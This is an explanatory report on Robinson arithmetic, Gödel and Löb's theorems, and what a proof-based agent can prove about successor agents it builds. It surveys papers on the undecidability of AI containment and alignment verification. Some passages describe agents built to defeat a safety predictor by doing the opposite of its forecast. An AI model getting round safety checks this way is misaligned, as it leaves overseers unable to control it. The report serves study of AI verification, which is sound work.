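# Robinson arithmetic Q and what a formal agent can prove about its successors

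## What is Q, and what has it to do with an agent that builds other agents?

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a formal theory of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) that the American mathematician Raphael Robinson presented in 1950. Its seven axioms cover zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They leave out mathematical induction, the principle behind most proofs about all natural numbers, and Q is too weak to prove even that x + y always equals y + x. But Q is still strong enough for Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems to apply. These theorems limit what can be proved in any consistent theory that contains Q and whose theorems a program can list.

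They therefore bear on a kind of agent that AI safety researchers have studied since about 2013. The agent is a program that takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is acceptable. Its possible actions include building another program and rewriting its own code. To judge such an action, it must prove things about what programs do, so T must contain some arithmetic. An agent that reasoned in Q alone would be close to useless, but Q matters because some limits apply to every theory that contains it, including T, as long as the theory is consistent and a program can list its theorems. Adding axioms to T doesn't remove these limits while both conditions hold.

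"Successor" has two meanings in this report. The successor function adds one to a number, and a successor agent is the program that a parent agent builds or becomes.

### The seven axioms

Q's language has the symbol 0 for zero, S for the successor function, and + and · for addition and multiplication. The number 2 appears in it as SS0, the successor of the successor of zero. The axioms hold for all numbers x and y:

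1. Sx ≠ 0. Zero is not the successor of any number.
2. If Sx = Sy, then x = y. Different numbers have different successors.
3. If x ≠ 0, then x = Sy for some y. Every number except zero comes directly after another.
4. x + 0 = x. Adding zero changes nothing.
5. x + Sy = S(x + y). Adding the number after y gives the number after x + y.
6. x · 0 = 0. Multiplying by zero gives zero.
7. x · Sy = (x · y) + x. Multiplying by the number after y adds one more x.

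Textbooks number the axioms differently, and some add an eighth. In the lecture notes *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Hetzl (2026) uses the eighth to define x ≤ y as "z + x = y for some z", which adds a symbol but no new assumption about the numbers.

"Q proves a sentence" means that the sentence follows from these axioms by a finite chain of steps in ordinary first-order logic. The chain for 2 + 2 = 4, for example, is short.

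- SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0), by axiom 5.
- S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0), by axiom 5 again.
- SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0, by axiom 4.

Q proves every other sum the same way. Adding n takes n applications of axiom 5 and then one of axiom 4, and axioms 6 and 7 reduce products to sums. Q also refutes false equations. If 2 equaled 1 (SS0 = S0), then axiom 2 would give S0 = 0, which axiom 1 rules out. Heck (2022) shows in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* that Q proves or refutes every equation and every inequality between particular numbers.

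### Each case without the general rule

Axiom 4 gives x + 0 = x. Q also proves each case of the reversed sum (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on), but it does not prove the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x.

Logicians can show that a statement has no proof by building a model in which the statement fails. A model is any collection of objects with operations on them that make all the axioms true. Whatever follows from the axioms holds in every model, so a single model in which 0 + x = x fails for some x shows that the axioms don't prove it for all x.

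Hetzl's model consists of the ordinary numbers and two extra objects, a and b. Each extra object is its own successor, so Sa = a and Sb = b. Ordinary numbers add and multiply as usual. The tables below give the sums and products that involve a or b, where m and n are any ordinary numbers.

| + | n | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | m + n | b | a |
| a | a | a | a |
| b | b | b | b |

| · | 0 | n (above 0) | a | b |
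|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | m · n | b | a |
| a | 0 | b | a | a |
| b | 0 | a | b | b |

The axioms still hold. Nothing has 0 as its successor, no two objects share a successor, and a and b are each their own successor. Since Sa = a, Axiom 5 requires x + a to be its own successor, which it is, because x + a is always either a or b. A similar check works for multiplication. But 0 + a = b, while a + 0 = a. In this model, 0 + x = x is false when x is a, and addition is not commutative, so Q proves neither law.

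The strangeness needs two extra objects. If there is only one, axiom 3 makes it its own successor. Axiom 5 then makes zero plus the object its own successor too, so zero plus the object must be the object itself. Heck uses a one-object extension, with Augustus Caesar as the extra object, to show that Q does not prove that every number differs from its successor.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, fixes these problems by adding induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language, it has the axiom that if φ(0) is true and φ(x) always implies φ(Sx), then φ(x) is true for every x. There are therefore infinitely many induction axioms. The one for "0 + x = x" lets PA prove that formula for every x in two steps. Axiom 4 gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx by axiom 5. Another induction proves that addition is commutative. The model with a and b violates the induction axiom for "0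 + x = x", because the formula is true at 0 and, whenever it is true at an object, it is also true at the object's successor, yet it is false at a.

The gap between proving each case and proving the general rule matters for programs. In Heck's example of exponentiation, Q proves what 2 to the power m is for each particular m, but does not prove that 2 to the power x exists for every x. So if a program computes powers of two, Q can prove that it halts on each particular input, such as 0, 1 or 50, but not that it halts on every input. PA can prove the general statement by induction.

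### Programs and proofs as numbers

Q's language can only describe numbers. To make statements about programs and proofs in it, we code each program and proof as a number, an idea that goes back to Gödel.

Heck's code for formulas assigns a different hexadecimal digit, from 1 to f, to each of the language's fifteen basic symbols. The symbol 0 gets the digit b and the equals sign gets f, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes bfb, or 3067 in decimal. The unused digit 0 can separate one formula from the next. A two-line sequence, "everything equals itself" followed by "0 = 0", becomes 4919f920bfb, or about five trillion. In some systems of logic, this sequence is a correct proof of 0 = 0. We can check whether a number codes a correct proof by decoding it and calculating whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.

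Programs get numbers in much the same way. Hetzl builds them from a few basic operations and packs the pieces together with a pairing function, which gives every pair (x, y) a number of its own:

⟨x, y⟩ = (x + y)(x + y + 1)/2 + y.

Under his scheme the program "add one" has the code 1, and the program that adds one twice has the code 521. The record of a finished run also has a code. Given a program, an input and a number y, we can tell by calculation alone whether y is the code of a record of a complete run of that program on that input.

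The classification of sentences as Σ1 or Π1 uses bounded tests, which involve searching only below some limit fixed in advance. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number passes this bounded test", and a Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this bounded test". "Program 521 halts on input 3" is Σ1 because it means that some number records a complete run. "There is a proof of φ in PA" is Σ1 for the same reason. "This program never opens the valve" is Π1 because it means that no number records a stretch of the program's run in which the valve opens. Safety properties of the form "it never does X" are generally Π1.

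Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. If some number passes the test, Q can verify the test for that number, because for each particular n it proves that the numbers up to n are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n. Objects such as a and b therefore cannot lie below an ordinary number. So whenever a program halts, Q proves that it halts. Q also refutes every false Π1 sentence, by checking a counterexample, but it does not prove every true one. Proving a true Π1 sentence takes a general argument, because checking a single number cannot settle it, and PA is far better equipped than Q to give such arguments.

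Codes also make it possible to list theorems. A program can run through 0, 1, 2 and so on, check whether each number codes a correct proof from the axioms of a theory, and print the last line of every proof it finds. A theory whose theorems some program can list in this way is computably enumerable. Q is computably enumerable, and so is PA, since a program can recognise induction axioms. Hetzl proves that the set of all true sentences of arithmetic is not computably enumerable. An agent that searches for proofs in T is in effect reading such a list and waiting for the sentence it needs. If the sentence has not appeared after a million entries, the agent cannot tell from the list alone whether it ever will.

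### Arithmetic inside other theories

An agent's designers might write T as a theory about sets, or about memory states and instructions, instead of using the language of arithmetic. The same limits still apply if the new theory interprets Q. A theory interprets Q if one can translate Q's language into the theory's language so that every theorem of Q becomes a theorem of that theory.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, is the standard example. It has only one symbol of its own, ∈, for "is a member of". In Hetzl's translation, "number" becomes "member of ω", where ω is a particular infinite set, so "for every x" becomes "for every x in ω". Zero becomes the empty set ∅, and the successor of x becomes x ∪ {x}, the set x with x itself added as a member. The number 1 is then {∅}, and 2 is {∅, {∅}}. Set theory defines addition and multiplication on ω by recursion.

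Under this translation, axiom 1 becomes the statement that x ∪ {x} is never empty, which set theory proves immediately because x is a member of x ∪ {x}. The other axioms take a little more work. Proving the translated axioms is enough, because the translation then turns any proof in Q, line by line, into a proof in set theory. So a theory that interprets Q can reproduce everything Q proves about programs.

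### An agent that acts on proofs

Traditional models of rational choice put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself. Building another agent is one example, because the agent must predict a reasoner much like itself, perhaps a faster one.

Proof-based agents are the simplest kind to study mathematically. Such an agent has a theory T, a set of possible actions, and a formula that defines which actions are acceptable. It searches for a proof in T that an action satisfies the formula, and may take the action if it finds one. Otherwise it falls back on a default, such as doing nothing. When the action is "start running program e", the formula has to cover what e will do afterwards.

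Researchers ask whether these agents "tile", meaning that an agent of some design approves successors of the same design, which approve their own successors, and so on without end. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) traces the question to 2013 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that must prove that their actions meet a criterion. The 2025 paper studies agents that maximise expected utility instead, but theorems about Q apply directly to the proof-based kind.

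The agent's theory T must include arithmetic because a successor agent has no fixed stopping time, and it may build further agents that have none either. "It never opens the valve" is therefore a claim about step n for every n. If T could describe only runs of up to a million steps, simulation could in principle answer every question about a successor agent's behaviour within that horizon, and Gödel's theorems would be no obstacle. To express a claim about every step, T needs a first step, a next step, and a way of encoding a run of any length as a single object. Zero and the successor function supply the steps, and the pairing function, which needs only addition and multiplication, supplies the encoding. T must also prove simple facts, such as that a given run ends with a given output. Q is enough for that. Heck notes that for every computable function, Q proves the correct value for each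 particular input.

This is a modelling assumption rather than a theorem. A designer could build an agent with a fixed horizon, but it could then approve successor agents only for a limited time. Somewhat weaker theories than Q would also serve. Q is the usual choice because it has finitely many axioms and because, as Heck remarks, it is hard to imagine anyone disputing them. A theory that can adequately describe open-ended programs will almost certainly contain or interpret those axioms.

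Once it does, the agent meets two separate limits. The first concerns facts about successor agents. For some program e, "e never opens the valve" will be true, but T will neither prove nor refute it. This follows from the essential undecidability of Q, which means that no algorithm decides what is provable in Q or in any consistent extension of it. The parent agent then finds no proof and rejects a harmless successor. This is tolerable, since the parent may find another program that does the same work and whose behaviour it can verify in T.

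The other limit concerns trust, and choosing a more transparent program does not remove it. A parent agent cannot check in advance every proof that its successor will find, particularly if the successor has more computing time. It is far more practical to approve the successor's method as a whole, by proving in T that whenever the successor proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, describes trust between logical agents this way. If the successor also reasons in T, the parent must prove in T that T's own proofs lead to true conclusions. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, rules this out for any T of the usual kind. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent and every proof the copy will ever find is correct.

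## Why is so weak a theory enough to leave facts about a successor agent unprovable?

Two facts about Q are enough to show that no consistent, computably enumerable theory containing it can prove every harmless program harmless. Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, and it proves the correct value of any computable function on any particular input.

### What Q can calculate

A bounded test is built from equations and inequalities between numbers, using "and", "or", "not" and searches up to a fixed limit, such as "every x ≤ 3 satisfies ψ(x)". Q proves or refutes the equations by calculation. For a search up to 3, it has to prove that only 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at or below 3, where x ≤ 3 means that z + x = 3 for some z.

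For the limit 0, suppose z + x = 0 and x is not 0. Then x = Sy for some y by axiom 3, and z + Sy = S(z + y) by axiom 5, which cannot be 0 by axiom 1. So x = 0. For the limit 1, suppose z + x = 1. Either x = 0, or x = Sy and S(z + y) = S0. In the latter case z + y = 0 by axiom 2, so y = 0 by the first case, and x = 1. The limits 2 and 3 work the same way. Q can therefore replace "every x ≤ 3 satisfies ψ(x)" with ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and ψ(3). By expanding every bounded search this way, Q proves each bounded test that succeeds and refutes each one that fails.

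Q can then prove any true Σ1 sentence by testing a single number that satisfies it. Q proves no false Σ1 sentences, because its axioms are true of the natural numbers. Simpson (2008) concludes in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness* that Q proves a Σ1 sentence if and only if the sentence is true.

To compute a function, Q must prove the correct output and also rule out every other output. Suppose a program outputs 9 on input 3. Q proves "some number records a run with input 3 and output 9" because it is a true Σ1 sentence. But "no number records a run with input 3 and output 8" is a Π1 sentence, and Q might not prove it, because in some model an extra object like a or b could satisfy the formula for being such a record.

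Hetzl avoids this by changing the formula. F(x, y) means that some z records a run with input x and output y, and that no competing record with a different output lies below y or z. Let k be the larger of the true output and the code of its record. Q proves that every object is either at most k or at least k. If a false output and its supposed record are both at most k, they are ordinary numbers, and Q refutes them by calculation. If either is at least k, the true record lies below it, which the extra condition rules out. So for each particular input on which the program halts, Q proves that F holds for the correct output and nothing else. Logicians then say that Q represents the function.

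Q again proves that the output is unique in each case, but not in general. Hetzl's example is the distance between x and y, defined as the d for which x = y + d or y = x + d. In the model with a and b, the distance from a to itself is both a and b.

### No algorithm decides what T proves

We can now prove that Q is essentially undecidable. Let T be any consistent extension of Q, and suppose some algorithm decides which sentences T proves. Let F(e, y) be the formula that represents "program e, run on its own code, outputs y".

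We can write a program D that takes a code e and uses the algorithm to check whether T proves F(e, 0). D outputs 1 if T proves it and 0 if not. D always halts because the algorithm does. Now we run D on its own code, d.

- If D outputs 1, then T proves F(d, 0). But the true output is 1, so Q proves that F(d, y) holds only when y = 1. T contains Q, so T also refutes F(d, 0), and T is inconsistent.
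- If D outputs 0, then T does not prove F(d, 0). But 0 is the true output, so Q proves F(d, 0), and therefore T does too.

Both outcomes contradict what we assumed, so the algorithm does not exist. This is a concrete version of Simpson's proof, which uses a pair of sets that no algorithm can separate. The proof works for any extra axioms in T that don't create a contradiction, even if they are false or infinite in number.

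Suppose a program can list the theorems of T. If T proved or refuted every sentence, we could decide whether T proves φ by reading the list until φ or its negation appeared. No algorithm can decide this, so T is incomplete, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes some sentence. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a theory that is still incomplete, because it contains Q and a program can list its theorems. Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete theory, but no program can list those sentences.

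According to *How Much Propositional Logic Suffices for Rosser's Essential Undecidability Theorem?* (Badia, Cintula and colleagues, 2020), J. Barkley Rosser established the essential undecidability of Peano arithmetic in 1936. Logicians then looked for weaker theories with the same property, of which Robinson's Q is the best known.

Researchers have also checked the theorems with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof. Natarajan Shankar verified Gödel's first incompleteness theorem with the Boyer–Moore prover in 1986, for a theory of finite sets. In 2005 Russell O'Connor published a proof in the Coq system that covers every consistent, computably axiomatised extension of a weak arithmetic close to Q. In 2023 Dominik Kirst and Benjamin Peters gave a Coq proof that Q itself is essentially undecidable. Their proof assumes as an axiom that every function definable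 in their setting is computable.

### A harmless successor that T cannot clear

Let T be a consistent, computably enumerable extension of Q. Incompleteness guarantees that T leaves some sentence undecided, but an example about a successor agent is more instructive. A parent agent is considering a program h that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, looking for a number that codes a proof in T of the sentence "h never opens the valve". If h finds such a proof, it opens the valve. Otherwise it keeps searching. Opening the valve is the only harm h could do.

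Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem allows the description of h to mention h without circularity. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives the theorem in a form that says that for any program m with two inputs, there is a program m* that does on each input x exactly what m does on the pair (m*, x). So m* can use its own code. Here m takes a code e and searches for T-proofs that program e never opens the valve.

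Let σ be the sentence "h never opens the valve", and suppose T proves σ. Then some number codes the proof, and h eventually reaches that number and opens the valve. This run has a finite record, so "h opens the valve" is a true Σ1 sentence, and Q proves it. T contains Q, so T proves both σ and its negation, which contradicts the assumption that T is consistent. Therefore T does not prove σ. Because no proof exists, h searches forever and never opens the valve, so σ is true and h is harmless.

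The same reasoning shows that a consistent extension of Q never proves a false Π1 sentence, because Q refutes every such sentence. So a parent agent that reasons in T will not approve a program based on a proof that wrongly concludes the program never opens the valve. It will only fail to approve some harmless programs.

A consistent T can still prove, falsely, that h is harmful. For example, PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem. But it proves its own inconsistency, and so proves that it proves every sentence, including σ. It therefore proves that h finds a proof of σ and opens the valve. If every Σ1 sentence T proves is true, this cannot happen, and T neither proves nor refutes σ.

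T together with Con(T), the sentence that T proves no contradiction, does prove σ if T has a modest amount of induction. If h opens the valve, it has found a T-proof that it never does. But "h opens the valve" is then a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves that as well, and T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, h never opens the valve. This argument can be carried out in T only if T proves that T proves every true Σ1 sentence. Hetzl shows that Q with induction for Σ1 formulas is enough, and both PA and the usual set theory include that much induction.

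A parent agent that accepted Con(T) as an axiom could therefore approve h. But a new program that searches the proofs of T + Con(T) would be harmless for the same reason, and the stronger theory could not prove that it is harmless. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that for any mechanical checker that never certifies a harmful program, there is a harmless program that it fails to certify, and this program is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the checker. Adding axioms to a checker therefore raises this limit on the program's length only by as much as it lengthens the checker. Pérez-Acle also built such programs for four checkers and confirmed that each checker failed to certify the program built for it.

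Pérez-Acle also gives an example with no self-reference, because a self-referential program like h is easy to dismiss as a trick. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program looks harmless in every feasible test run, but nobody has proved the conjecture. T may well prove it, although T cannot prove σ. Until a parent agent finds a proof, it has to reject this program, even though the program is short and readable.

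### How little arithmetic is enough

Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Robinson showed in *Undecidable Theories* (1953) that removing any one of Q's axioms leaves a theory that is still undecidable but no longer essentially undecidable. The remaining theory is undecidable because, if A is the removed axiom, Q proves φ exactly when the other six axioms prove "A implies φ". An algorithm that decided what those six prove would therefore also decide Q, which no algorithm can do.

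To prove the other half, we need a structure in which the remaining six axioms hold and whose true sentences an algorithm can decide. Those sentences then form a consistent, decidable extension of the six axioms. A simple structure of this kind exists whichever axiom is removed.

| Axiom removed | A decidable structure in which the other six hold |
|---|---|
| 1 (zero is not a successor) | Only 0 exists, and it is its own successor |
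| 2 (different numbers have different successors) | Only 0 and 1 exist, S1 = 1, and sums and products stop at 1 |
| 3 (every number but zero is a successor) | The non-negative real numbers, with Sx = x + 1 |
| 4 (x + 0 = x) | The natural numbers, with x + y redefined as y, x · 0 as 0 and x · Sy as x |
| 5 (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | The natural numbers, with x + y redefined as x and every product as 0 |
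| 6 (x · 0 = 0) | The natural numbers and ∞, where S∞ = ∞, any sum with ∞ is ∞ and every product is ∞ |
| 7 (x · Sy = (x · y) + x) | The natural numbers with ordinary addition and every product equal to 0 |

Simpson lists the complete theory of the real numbers as decidable, which is surprising given that the reals have both addition and multiplication. The theory is decidable because none of its formulas can pick out the whole numbers from the other reals, so they cannot describe step 1, step 2 and so on of a program's run.

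None of this helps an agent's designer avoid the problem. In these structures, the formulas for programs and runs no longer have their intended meaning, so the parent would learn nothing about h from a proof that "h never opens the valve". Deleting an axiom that the rest of T implies doesn't help either. For example, PA's other axioms prove axiom 3 by induction, so PA proves the same theorems without it.

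Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson described a theory weaker than Q, called R, that is also essentially undecidable. R has almost no general laws, and Badia and colleagues list its axioms. For all particular numbers m and n, the axioms give the values of m + n and m · n and, if m and n are different, state that they are. For each particular n, they also state that x ≤ n exactly when x is one of 0, 1, ..., n, and that every x is either at most n or at least n. The proof with the program D used only facts of these kinds, so it also works for R.

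R needs infinitely many axioms. Any finite set of them mentions numbers only up to some limit, and is true in a finite structure where counting stops just beyond that limit. An algorithm can decide every sentence about a finite structure by checking every case. Such a structure corresponds to an agent with a fixed horizon.

Changing the rules of logic does little to avoid undecidability either. Badia and colleagues prove essential undecidability for a variant of R in a logic much weaker than classical logic. In their variant, addition and multiplication are only relations, so two numbers need not have exactly one sum.

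Removing multiplication from the language does make a difference, because the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone, called Presburger arithmetic, is complete and decidable. Mojżesz Presburger proved this in 1929. Every set of numbers that its formulas can define is eventually periodic, meaning that beyond some point it repeats with a fixed period, as the even numbers do. The perfect squares do not repeat, so no formula defines them. The formulas also cannot define the pairing function, which uses multiplication. A parent agent could use Presburger arithmetic to check that one step of a successor's loop raises a counter by at most 3, but not to describe arbitrary open-ended runs.

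### From undecidability to claims about AI

Most papers that apply these ideas to AI start from programs rather than theories. Their main tool is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

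The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program M and input w, we can build a program that silently runs M on w and, if M halts, then behaves like q. This program has the property if and only if M halts on w. An algorithm that decides whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

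In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal article 2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of reduction to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent program. They assume the best case, a perfectly reliable set of control strategies written in a precise programming language. A program that first runs M on w and then does harm is harmful exactly when M halts on w. A procedure that sorted all programs into harmful and harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

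Later papers extend the claim. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given alignment function. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the history of an agent's interaction with its environment as the output of a program, and concludes that every non-trivial property of an agent's behaviour is undecidable. This conclusion requires that some agents in the class can run arbitrary programs, since Rice's theorem does not hold for every restricted class.

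Franco and Gershenson attribute that power to the tools that surround a language model. A single pass through a model is a bounded computation, but current agents write code, run it and read the result. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that asks its computer to run a program p and, once p halts, asks for a dangerous program, so predicting the dangerous request requires knowing whether p halts. They also show that for any algorithm that predicts whether agents are safe, there is an agent that gets the algorithm's prediction about itself and does the opposite.

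Gumbau Mezquita makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He argues that no algorithm can determine whether a safety property that holds now will survive a system's next change to itself, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. His argument from Gödel's theorem requires the verifier's theory to contain PA, although containing Q would be enough. He also mistakenly writes that first-order logic is too weak to contain PA, which is itself a first-order theory.

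The core mathematics in these papers is mostly decades old and undisputed. But the step from "no algorithm judges every program correctly" to "nobody can build an AI that is verifiably safe" needs scrutiny.

### What a builder can and cannot avoid

A builder, like a parent agent looking for a more transparent successor, needs only one program that does the job and that it can verify. Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose that alignment should come from the system's architecture, with a constraint that guarantees it always halts, rather than from tests on an arbitrary finished model. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) similarly traces the difficulty to treating rules such as "this agent stays within its refund limit" as properties of programs in a fully general language.

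For some properties, this reply is better than it first appears. Any program p can be wrapped in an interpreter that runs p step by step but skips every instruction to open the valve. A theory like PA proves, for every p, that the wrapped program never opens the valve. If p is harmless, the wrapped version does exactly what p does, only more slowly. So although T cannot prove that h is harmless, it can prove that the wrapped version of h is, and the same method works for every other harmless program.

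A similar method works for confidentiality. Pérez-Acle calls a program confidential if it publishes the same output for both values of a secret bit. No mechanical checker can certify every confidential program or detect every leak. But the builder can always run the program with the secret bit fixed at 0. This modified program is provably confidential, and it publishes the same output as the original if the original was confidential.

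The trick fails for the requirement that a program eventually answers every input. Suppose that whenever T proves that a program always answers, it does. List the programs for which T proves this as e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, and let g be the program that, on input n, runs eₙ on n and adds 1 to the answer. Then g always answers, but it differs from every eₙ on input n, so no program that computes the same function as g is on the list. However the builder writes code for that function, T cannot prove that the code always answers.

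How much a builder loses this way depends on T. If T can prove that some time limit is always finite, then T can verify any program that stops at that limit and gives a default answer if it hasn't finished. So any function the builder loses must take longer to compute than every such limit. With PA, these limits include towers of exponentials and far larger bounds, so the builder loses no practical task. An agent limited to Q would lose many functions, including powers of two.

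The wrapper also works only if harm is an instruction that an interpreter can recognise when it comes up. Opening a valve may be such an instruction, but sending a message that persuades someone else to open it is not. Franco and Gershenson define danger by what a program computes, so any program equivalent to a dangerous one is also dangerous. By Rice's theorem, no filter can recognise exactly the programs in such a class. A filter can still block all of them if it also blocks harmless ones, with some loss of usefulness. They also show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group, so a builder can't establish that a population of successors is safe by verifying each one separately.

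Builders sometimes have to judge programs they did not write. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that receives code from an AI assistant, and shows that the gatekeeper can work without reaching a verdict on every program. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every harmful one. Whether such a list exists depends on which programs the gatekeeper must admit. It cannot meet an obligation to admit every harmless program, but it can easily meet one to admit those that arrive with a valid proof.

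He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that they rarely defeat a checker. This is somewhat reassuring, but an assistant's code is not random, and an adversary could choose a program that defeats the checker.

Time limits make every question decidable in principle, but finding the answer can take a lot of computation. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within its first N steps, running it for N steps settles the matter. Pérez-Acle proves that, on standard models of a computer, no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case, because a short program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and some programs of roughly 100 bits would force a perfect checker to take a comparable number of steps. For agents with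 bounded memory and running time, Franco and Gershenson find that the safety problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that an algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. But a builder that writes simple programs does not need to solve the worst case.

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that checking a finite, halting system settles only that system, while a self-modifying one needs a guarantee across every finite configuration it might become. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no program can list the sentences that hold in all finite structures. But a builder does not need such a general guarantee, because an agent can refuse every change to its own code except those it has proved to preserve the safety property. It never has to decide whether the changes it refuses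 are safe. Such an agent can keep changing, so undecidability alone does not force the choice he poses between generality and lasting certification. However, this policy is sound only if the proofs that later versions accept are correct, and the parent must approve the policy before anyone has found those proofs.

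## Why can an agent not prove that its successor's proofs are to be trusted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They worked out what a parent agent would have to prove to trust a successor that reasons in the same theory T, and showed that the natural proof fails.

### A successor that acts only on proofs

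Suppose the goal is to close a valve. Its control panel accepts a numeric code only once. Some codes close the valve, and all the others jam it open permanently. T includes a description of the panel's program, so T can in principle prove what each code does. The parent could search for a good code itself, but it would rather start a faster successor and have it do the search.

The successor goes through the theorems of T one by one. When it reaches a theorem of the form "if the successor enters code b, the valve closes", it enters b and stops. If it never reaches one, it enters nothing. A few symbols make the parent's problem precise:

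- G is the goal, "the valve closes".
- D(b) is the sentence "the successor enters code b".
- φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".
- □φ is the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ", which means that some number codes a proof of φ in T.

The parent acts only on proofs too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept an action if it either achieves the goal or changes nothing, so an idle successor is not a problem. But the parent must still prove that any code the successor enters will close the valve. In slightly simplified notation, its target is:

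For every b, D(b) → G.

The parent gets most of the way by reading the successor's program. Only one instruction in it enters a code, and the program reaches that instruction only after finding the right kind of theorem. So T proves:

For every b, D(b) → □(D(b) → G).

In words, the successor enters b only if T proves that entering b closes the valve. To reach its target, the parent now needs to remove the box. It needs what we can call the trust statement:

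For every b, □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G).

If the successor enters b, then T proves D(b) → G. By the trust statement, D(b) → G is then true. Since the successor enters b, the valve closes.

The trust statement is part of the soundness schema, the collection of statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". Anyone who relies on T already believes the trust statement, but the parent must prove it in T.

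### Why the parent cannot check the proofs beforehand

The parent could avoid the trust statement by finding the successor's proof first. For any fixed limit k, T proves "if some number below k codes a proof of φ, then φ" by checking each number below k. If one of them codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, T proves that none does. But this is the search that the parent wanted to hand over to the successor, and the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length.

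Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this a requirement on any model of self-improvement, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took place, gives the reason in *New report* (2015). An agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about those actions abstractly.

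People already reason about agents whose exact actions they cannot predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. But as *Vingean reflection* points out, they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that its moves would be aimed at winning. The formal model requires the parent to reason about its successor in this way. The parent may mention the successor's actions only in general statements, such as "for every b", so it may not work out that the successor will enter 4071 and then check 4071.

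The valve example has an easier solution. The successor could run the panel's program on each code in a simulation and enter a code only if the simulated valve closes. The parent can prove in T that the simulation matches the panel, so it never has to trust a proof it hasn't seen. This works whenever the designers can write down a fixed test for a good action and prove that the test is right. A general-purpose successor has no such test, since its designers want it to act on whatever sound argument it discovers. The obvious general test is whether T proves that the action is good, but the parent cannot prove in T that this test is right.

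### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which a suitable theory neither proves nor refutes. Henkin wanted to know whether the opposite kind of sentence is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and his proof gave a more general result:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

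According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. This is Löb's rule, and it holds even though PA proves only true sentences about the natural numbers.

The proof relies on three properties of □, the derivability conditions. Löb distilled them from more complicated conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, give them these names:

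- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Distributivity: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Internal necessitation: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because "T proves φ" is a Σ1 sentence, and Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. For distributivity, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. T has to prove that this works for any two such proofs, which takes some induction.

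Internal necessitation is necessitation carried out inside T. T must prove, for an arbitrary proof of φ in T, that T can verify that proof. This follows if T proves that T proves every true Σ1 sentence, and Q with induction for Σ1 formulas is enough for that.

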